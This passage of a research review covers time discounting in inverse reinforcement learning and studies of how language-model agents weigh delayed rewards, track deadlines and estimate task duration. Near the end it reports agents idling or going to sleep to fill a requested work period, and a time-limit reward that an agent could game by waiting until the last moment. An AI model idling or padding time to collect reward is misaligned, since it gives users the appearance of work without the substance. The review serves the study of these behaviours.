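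If an agent doesn't discount exponentially, its preferences can change over time, and the modeller also has to specify how it deals with those changes. Skalse and Abate define separate models for naive, sophisticated and committed planners (they call the last "resolute"). In their example, joining a gym gives a reward of −1, exercising there on the next step gives −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. An agent that discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, but after joining it values the rest at −16 + 15 = −1. A committed agent joins and exercises, a naive one joins and goes home, and a sophisticated one never joins. A modeller who assumes the wrong type could conclude that the sophisticated agent doesn't care about fitness.

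Each model also allows for some randomness, so the agent chooses more valuable actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one. With unlimited data, a modeller who knows the discount function, the type of planner and the amount of randomness can work out exactly how much better one action is than another in each situation. Skalse and Abate prove that, for naive and sophisticated agents, the modeller can learn nothing more, because any two reward functions that give the same differences between actions produce the same behaviour.

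Suppose a person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and can have a treat worth 12 now or go to a class. Here are two possible reward functions for the class:

| Reward from the class today | Reward from the class tomorrow | Value today, hyperbolic with k = 1 | Value today, exponential with factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 15 | 27 |
| 20 | −10 | 15 | 11 |

The person prefers the class to the treat by the same margin in both cases, so watching this choice any number of times won't reveal whether they enjoy the class or endure it for the sake of tomorrow. Suppose a designer has an assistant apply a discount factor of 0.9 to the learnt rewards, to help this person choose more patiently. If the first row is true but the assistant has learnt the second, it will recommend the treat, although the class is worth more than twice as much.

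Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps. If the two discount functions treat a one-step delay differently, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second. They conclude that inverse reinforcement learning alone can't show how a person who discounts hyperbolically would act if they discounted exponentially.

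This is a real limit, and it comes from learning rewards under one discount function and using them under another. Hyperbolic discounting isn't the cause, since the theorem applies equally to two exponential agents with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95. The theorem also doesn't imply that an algorithm will pick the wrong reward function. In the example, the designer could just ask the person whether they enjoyed the class.

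### Assuming the wrong discount function

The modeller may also assume the wrong discount function while learning the rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analyse this error for agents that discount exponentially. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way. They prove that however slightly the assumed discount factor differs from the true one, the learnt reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which means that the two are almost unrelated.

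A small error in the assumed discount factor can matter a lot. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 can have 10 now, or 1,000 now followed by a loss of 1,040 on the next step. It values the second option at 1,000 − 988 = 12, so it prefers it. A modeller who assumes a factor of 0.94 can explain this choice perfectly with a loss of about 1,051, which also gives a value of 12. But at the agent's true discount factor, a loss of 1,051 would make the second option worth only about 1.5, and the agent should take the 10.

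The error matters here because two very large rewards almost cancel out. Many tasks don't have such rewards, so a slightly wrong discount factor should do less harm in them. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid the problem, although the modeller would have to be sure that the restricted set still includes the true one. They leave open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting.

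### Leaving out the clock

A modeller can make a worse mistake by leaving out the date altogether. In Skalse and Abate's 2025 models, all the discount functions depend on delay rather than the date. These functions can represent a rolling horizon, but they can represent a fixed deadline only if the state includes the time, or if the agent is committed and measures delay from its first step. Skalse and Abate don't determine exactly what an observer can infer from the behaviour of committed agents, mainly because these agents' choices can depend on the time.

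Suppose that at noon every day from Monday to Friday, the Friday agent can have 10 immediately or 11 at noon the next day. It waits for the 11 on the first four days and takes the 10 on Friday, because the 11 would arrive after the deadline. A modeller who doesn't record the dates sees the agent face the same choice five times and choose differently once. They might conclude that the agent is partly random, or that its discount factor fell below 10/11 for the last choice, which would make it an agent that reverses its plans.

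| Model | Explanation of the five choices | Prediction on Monday for 10 on Friday or 11 on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | waits 80% of the time | prefers the 11 about 80% of the time |
| Discount factor that falls on Friday | waits until its patience runs out | prefers the 11 |
| Fixed deadline | waits whenever the 11 will arrive in time | prefers the 10 |

The modeller who assumes the falling discount factor will expect the agent to plan on Monday to wait for Saturday's 11, and may try to help by binding the agent to that plan. But the agent never meant to wait, and the modeller could have learned this by asking it on Monday about Friday's choice.

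Recording the time doesn't by itself show that an agent has a deadline, because a committed agent that discounts hyperbolically from its first step also answers the same question differently at different times. In an example from Skalse and Abate's appendix, such an agent takes a reward of 2 immediately at step 0, but at step 2 it waits one step for a reward of 3. A modeller can tell this agent from the Friday agent by starting copies of each on different days. The Friday agent's behaviour will always change on Friday, while the committed agent's will change a set number of steps after it starts.

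## What tests of language-model agents have found

Many AI agents run on large language models, which researchers have tested in two ways. Some researchers offer a model a choice between earlier and later rewards to measure its preferences. Others set it a time limit or ask it how long a task took, to find out whether it can track time. A model can do badly on the second kind of test and still have stable preferences.

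### Patience on questionnaires

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, by Ian Rios-Sialer and colleagues, reports that language models discount the future much less steeply than people do. The researchers gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices, each between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. They fitted a hyperbolic discount function to the answers and got discount rates (k) below 0.005 per day, three to eight times lower than the human figure of about 0.013. A person with k = 0.013 values 100 in thirty days at 72 today, while a model with k = 0.004 values it at 89.

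The models no longer appeared patient when the researchers also used a finer method, adjusting the later sum in each question until the model switched from one option to the other. This method found "extreme and inconsistent present bias". Reasoning step by step before answering made the 4-billion-parameter model more impatient, but it made the 8-billion-parameter model oddly willing to wait when the prompt gave it the role of a clinical patient. The low values of k may therefore reflect the design of the questionnaire more than the models' preferences.

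Qwen3-4B gave even stranger answers to Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*. They varied how long the model would have to wait for the later payment and how much larger that payment was, then estimated the chance that it would wait. The longer the wait, the less extra money the model needed. Suppose a model wants 130 to give up 100 now and wait a month, but only 120 to wait a year. It then gives a weight of 0.77 to a reward a month away and 0.83 to one a year away, so it should rather have 100 in a year than 100 in a month. The larger Qwen3-8B wanted more money for longer waits, as people do, though it discounted only weakly over short ones. (Both models reasoned before answering. Tak and colleagues left out models that don't, because these often violate basic conditions such as having no cycles in their preferences.)

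The wording of the prompt also affects whether models choose earlier or later rewards. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) adapted experiments on human subjects and compared several models with a sample of people. They measured how much a model's choices change between a prompt that encourages it to think of the future and one that encourages it to think of the present, which they call the "manipulability" of its time orientation. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future, but only partly adapted their choices to the identity or country of the person they were deciding for. The models that correctly handled the task favoured the future when asked to decide for themselves as AIs.

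Mazyaki and colleagues regard manipulability as useful because an assistant should be able to match its user's patience. But it also complicates testing. If Monday's prompt mentions long-term goals and Friday's doesn't, a model may choose differently for reasons unrelated to the date.

Researchers can also change a model's patience without changing the prompt. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed vector to the internal activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without reasoning first. This multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Scaling the vector up further made the model's writing worse.

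### Rewards that arrive after the deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models respect a stated deadline. Each prompt offered an investment paying $20,000 in six months or one paying at least $100,000 in ten years. Most prompts gave a date by which the results had to count, from one month to fifty years away. The researchers tested each of 30 models on 960 prompts, varying the size of the later payment, the order and labels of the options, and the surrounding story.

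With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 can arrive in time. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year investment.

| Stated deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| 6 months | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
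| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

Qwen3-4B seemed to treat a longer deadline as a cue to favor long-term options. It chose the ten-year investment increasingly often as the deadline moved from six months to five years, although the investment would have paid out after the deadline every time.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 nearly always picked whichever option came first, so its figures near 50% reflect the order of the options rather than uncertainty. When the researchers swapped the order, the model chose the same option in at most 6% of cases for these three deadlines. A tester who listed the options in a different order on Monday and on Friday would see what looks like a plan reversal.

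The strongest models did far better than the small Qwen models. Anthropic's Claude models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 all chose the investment that could arrive in time in 95–100% of cases. Newer models now outperform all of these, so the Qwen failures are a poor guide to what a current agent would do.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models succeeded by following a crude rule, "under ten years, take the earlier option", without working out what could arrive in time. They point out that the smaller Claude models start to choose by position when the deadline is twenty or fifty years away. Their argument isn't convincing, because the later payment always takes ten years in this test, so the crude rule gives the same answers as correct reasoning. Shortening the wait for the later payment to seven years and setting a deadline of eight would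 distinguish the two, because a model using the crude rule would still take the $20,000.

The prompts without a deadline give some evidence about the models' patience. Waiting for $100,000 after ten years instead of taking $20,000 after six months is equivalent to earning a return of about 18% a year, and waiting for $300,000 is equivalent to about 33%. GPT-5.4 chose the $100,000 in 62.5% of cases and the $300,000 every time. Claude Haiku 4.5's choices varied with the order of the options. It chose the later payment 100% of the time when that payment was listed second and 23% of the time when it was listed first, an average of 62%.

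### What answers from a single date can show

None of these three studies retests a model on the same dated rewards at a later date. They provide evidence about stationarity and about whether a model respects a deadline, but no direct evidence about dynamic consistency.

These tests provide little evidence even about stationarity. In the 27-question test, the smaller sum is always available today, so the answers don't show what the model would choose if both payments came a month later. The formula that Tak and colleagues fitted assumes stationarity, because it includes the wait and the premium but not the date of the earlier payment.

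A questionnaire can still reveal more about a language model than about a person, because a finished model's parameters don't change between Monday and Friday. If a prompt states only delays and gives no date, the model receives the same text on both days and answers the same way, apart from random variation. Its preferences on such prompts must therefore be time-invariant. By Halevy's theorem, a model that shows a static reversal on these prompts will also reverse its plan when the rewards come closer.

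The argument doesn't cover agents that see the date or read notes on their earlier decisions, as many working agents do. Testing such agents requires asking them again, as in the three-question test.

### Judging how long a task takes

A language model has no internal clock, so the time is part of its state only if its input includes it.

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. The tasks ranged from trivial programs to hard ones and took 1 to 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, underestimated, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the true duration, and their estimates were almost unrelated to the true times. Garikaparthi's summary that models overshoot by four to seven times therefore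 fits only GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

The models were also bad at saying which of two tasks would take longer. Garikaparthi chose 26 difficult pairs, including 11 in which the task with the harder-sounding label finishes first. GPT-5 got only 2 of those 11 right. Some of the gaps were tiny (9.4 seconds against 10.1 in one pair), so a score near chance would prove little. But GPT-5 scored below chance, which suggests that it was judging by how hard the task sounded, although 11 pairs is a small sample.

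GPT-4o's estimates of how long tasks took were inaccurate even for tasks it had just finished. It estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8 seconds, and 30 seconds for longer tasks that took ten minutes.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, got very different results by testing newer models in their usual harnesses, the programs that let a model run commands and edit files. They used Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. After an agent finished one of 23 tasks, they asked it how long the task had taken. In an ordinary session, Sol's answers were typically wrong by a factor of only 1.07. When they removed timestamps and other time cues from the session record, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Astra's and Fable's rose to about 2.6.

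Much of that increase for the two OpenAI models came from short quiz questions. Without those, the typical error was a factor of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. Even so, these agents seem to learn elapsed time mostly from logs and tool outputs. Garikaparthi's models had neither, which probably explains much of the difference between the studies.

An agent cannot use a log to find out how long a task will take before it starts. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents for forecasts on 222 tasks and compared them with the time the agents took when left to themselves. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes. The median actual time was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol, and their forecasts were typically off by factors of 2.6, 2.9 and 3.8, respectively. The agents usually overestimated how long they would take, whereas people tend to underestimate how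 long their own tasks will take.

### Using the time when it is given

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants take account of elapsed time when deciding whether to look something up again. If a user asks for a share price twice, the first answer will probably still do after ten seconds, but after a day the assistant should check again. The researchers wrote 76 scenarios, some about things that change within seconds and others about things that hardly change at all. From these they generated 1,864 conversations, each in three versions with a short, medium or long gap before the user's last question. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases where the judges clearly agreed on whether the assistant should look again or answer at once.

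Each model's score is the average of how often it looked again when people thought it should and how often it answered directly when people thought it should. A model that always looks again, or never does, scores 50%.

Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation look identical, and the best score was just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model reached 65%, and most models looked things up more often, whether or not people thought they should. They also looked things up more often in long conversations, perhaps using the number of messages to judge how old a piece of information was.

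Telling the models exactly how much time had passed helped little, so poor date arithmetic can't be the main problem. The Qwen3 models' written reasoning suggests a simpler explanation: they rarely took time into account. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts contained a timestamp, and at most 16% contained any word related to time.

A general reminder that time had passed made almost no difference. A detailed prompt with worked examples helped o3 and o4-mini a lot but did little for most of the other models. Training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues trained several small open models on pairs of good and bad decisions from some of the scenarios, and the models then scored much higher on the remaining scenarios.

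### Negotiating against a clock

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, by Neil Sehgal and colleagues, pairs of agents had four, five or six minutes to negotiate a job offer. Each message used up the time the agent took to reply plus the time a person would need to say it at 150 words a minute. Every agent knew this rule and the total time. Half the pairs also saw the time left at every turn.

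OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when it was told the time limit only once, and in 97 of 300 with the countdown. When the limit was five to nine messages instead of a length of time, the same model reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations, which shows that it could finish a negotiation but often didn't do so in time.

The countdown hardly changed what the agents asked for. Their first offers had almost the same combined value to the two sides in both conditions (20,088 and 20,046 points). But an agent with a countdown had over six times the odds of accepting an offer of the same value. The countdown had mainly changed when the agents were willing to settle, though an observer who saw only the acceptances might think it had changed what they wanted from the job.

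A countdown shows the agent how much time is left and also prompts it to hurry. Sehgal and colleagues tested a short message, repeated every turn, that told the agent the deadline was approaching and to act with urgency, without saying how much time was left. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached even more deals with this message than with the countdown. Part of its difficulty was therefore in acting on the deadline.

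In May 2026, the researchers compared the countdown with two other aids. The first repeated the total time limit at every turn, which raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's rate of deals from 2.3% to 6.7%, compared with 23.0% with a countdown. The second told the agents to work out the time left themselves before each message, with the results below.

| Model | Told the limit once | Shown the time left | Told to work out the time left |
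|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 24% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 35% | 14% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest did best when instructed to keep track of the time itself, so it could estimate the time well enough to act on it but normally didn't do so. The same instruction had no effect on GPT-5-mini's performance. When the researchers repeated the test without counting speaking time, the instruction made GPT-5-mini perform much worse.

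The countdown gave a statistically clear benefit in only five of ten model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever reached a deal with or without it, so its results can't show whether it took the time into account. Other configurations, such as Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, spent so long reasoning before each message that they had time to send only a few.

### Finishing within a time limit

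In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how long each model took over mathematics and science problems, then allowed it three quarters of that time. The models had a timer but had to decide for themselves whether and when to check it. The table shows how often they finished in time on three sets of problems (AIME and MATH are mathematics, GPQA is graduate-level science).

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH | Share of problems on which it used the timer |
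|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33% | 43% | 75% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 48% | 34% | 8–40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 36% | 48% | 53–94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 18% | 38% | 6–10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 34% | 46% | 26–52% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 53% | 52% | 56% | 100% |

GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-14B mostly did not use the timer. DeepSeek-V3.2 always used it but still exceeded the time limit on two thirds of the AIME problems. The untrained Qwen models barely lengthened their reasoning when given more time.

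Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in two stages, first on examples of solutions that kept to a time limit and then with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, a late answer received no reward. A correct answer within the limit received a fixed reward plus a bonus proportional to sin(π/2 × t/T), where t is the time taken and T is the limit. The trained model was on time more often and adjusted the length of its reasoning to the time available. On MATH, though, training on the examples alone produced the whole improvement.

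A correct answer given halfway through the allowed time earns 71% of the bonus, and the same answer given just before the limit earns nearly all of it, so an agent with its answer ready can gain by waiting. This objective depends on the clock, but the start and the limit are both fixed, so an agent that waits until the last moment is following a consistent plan. The designers wanted agents to use the extra time to reason better, but a correct answer earns the same bonus if the agent spent that time idle.

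### Working for as long as someone asks

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also found idling when they told agents how long to work. They added a sentence to each of 222 tasks asking the agent to work for the full length of a stated period, and ran each task with three periods. The longest was typically sixteen times the shortest, and across all tasks the periods ranged from about a minute to sixty hours. No timer forced the agents to stop at the requested time.

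| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | factor of 2.9 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | factor of 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | factor of 1.2 | 12.1 times |

Fable overran most short requests and stopped early on most long ones. It mostly worked for as long as the task needed, except on open-ended jobs where there was always something left to improve. The researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on some of the tasks, and found that most of the difference came from the model rather than the harness. Sol and Astra ran in the same harness, so the gap between them also suggests that newer models are getting better at keeping to the requested time.

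An agent that finishes on time may not have used all of that time productively. Of the 158 Astra runs with records clear enough to judge, Astra spent the final stretch re-checking earlier work in 74, and in 14 it explicitly went to sleep after it seemed to have finished. On about two thirds of tasks, every agent scored the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest, so Astra often had little to do with the extra time.

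Fable, running in Codex, had 75 seconds to answer one hard question. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, started counting the 75 seconds from then, and answered after fifteen minutes. In effect, it followed a rule with a fixed start time but used the wrong start time.

### Good answers that come too late

An agent can also miss a deadline without misjudging anything, because it is slow or because other users are keeping the server busy. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, studied this in a simulated laboratory where a model decides whether to accept or reject a sample. If no answer arrives in time, the system rejects the sample automatically. They measured how quickly answers arrive and how valuable they are, but did not test whether the model knows the time.

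In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged 1,200 samples, once with reasoning and once without. The researchers then calculated that about 45% of the reasoned answers would have met a 2.1-second deadline. Compared with automatic rejection, the on-time answers were worth 0.05 more on average and the late ones 0.25 more, because the model reasoned longest where reasoning helped most.

This makes it easy to overestimate the benefit of reasoning. The reasoned answers were worth 0.16 on average, so someone who knew only this and the 45% would expect a gain of about 0.073 per decision. The true gain was 0.45 × 0.05, or about 0.023. Comparing only similar samples lowers the estimate to 0.047, which is still twice the true gain. The error reappeared when the test was repeated on 300 new samples.

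They also ran a smaller comparison of four models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The best choice depended on the deadline. At 2.1 seconds, Sonnet without reasoning delivered the most value, while Opus's answers were excellent but mostly late. Telling Haiku and Opus the real deadline, instead of telling them they had 60 seconds, changed the value delivered by an estimated 0.02 at most. If these models adjusted their reasoning to the deadline at all, it gained them little, though the estimate is too rough to rule out a somewhat larger effect.

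When the number of simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor rose from 8 to 56, the share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79% to 1.4%. Someone who looked only at which samples the system accepted on a quiet Monday and a busy Friday might mistake this effect of server load for the agent becoming much more cautious.

### Mistaking a wrong clock for a change of mind

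Suppose an agent has to submit a bid by 17:00. A rough bid, worth 60, will be ready at 14:00, and a polished one, worth 100, at 16:30. In the morning the agent plans to submit the polished bid. At 14:00 it mistakenly thinks it is 16:45. Polishing will take another two and a half hours, so it expects to finish at 19:15 and submits the rough bid instead.

The bidding agent still prefers a polished bid at 16:30 to a rough one at 14:00. It took the 60 because it believed the polished bid would be late and worth nothing. Its behavior, however, looks just like that of the hyperbolic agent that takes 100 on day 30.

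An agent that underestimates how late it is looks like a procrastinator. If it thinks at 16:50 that it is only 14:00, it will keep polishing its work and miss the deadline, even though it never preferred to miss it.

Misjudging future delays can cause reversals too. Suppose an agent discounts by a constant factor of 0.9 for every day that a delay seems to last, but a delay of d days seems to it like √d days. On day 0, day 31 seems only 0.09 days further off than day 30, so it values 110 on day 31 as much as 109 on day 30 and plans to wait. On day 30 the last day seems like a full day, the 110 is worth 99, and it takes the 100. If it calculated the delays from the dates, it would choose the 100 from the start. (The forecasts in *AgentTime* rose roughly in proportion to the true times, so those agents showed no distortion as strong as this, at least about their own tasks.)

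To find out what went wrong with the bid, a tester could stop the agent at 14:00, make several copies of it, tell each copy something different about the time, and ask which bid it would submit. There are at least three possible faults. The agent may not know the time. It may see the time but fail to use it, like many of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested. Or it may really prefer whatever comes soonest.

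| What the copy learns at 14:00 | Agent that has lost track of time | Agent that ignores the clock | Agent that prefers the nearest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the time | rough bid | rough bid | rough bid |
| That it is 14:00 | polished bid | rough bid | rough bid |
| That it is 14:00 and the polished bid will be ready at 16:30, before the deadline | polished bid | polished bid | rough bid |

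Only the agent in the last column has preferences that changed between the morning and the afternoon.

This test avoids a weakness of the negotiation experiment. In that experiment, a countdown and a reminder to hurry both pushed the agents towards accepting a deal, so a better result with the countdown didn't prove that they had lacked information about the time. In this test, knowing the correct time should make the agent wait, whereas a sense of urgency would not.

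Two studies have each used part of the method needed to test dynamic consistency. Sehgal and colleagues varied what agents knew about the time but never asked them to rank the same options again later. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko copied finished sessions, removed the time cues from some of the copies, and asked how long the task had taken. A new test could combine these methods by copying a session halfway through a task and asking the agent which dated reward it prefers.
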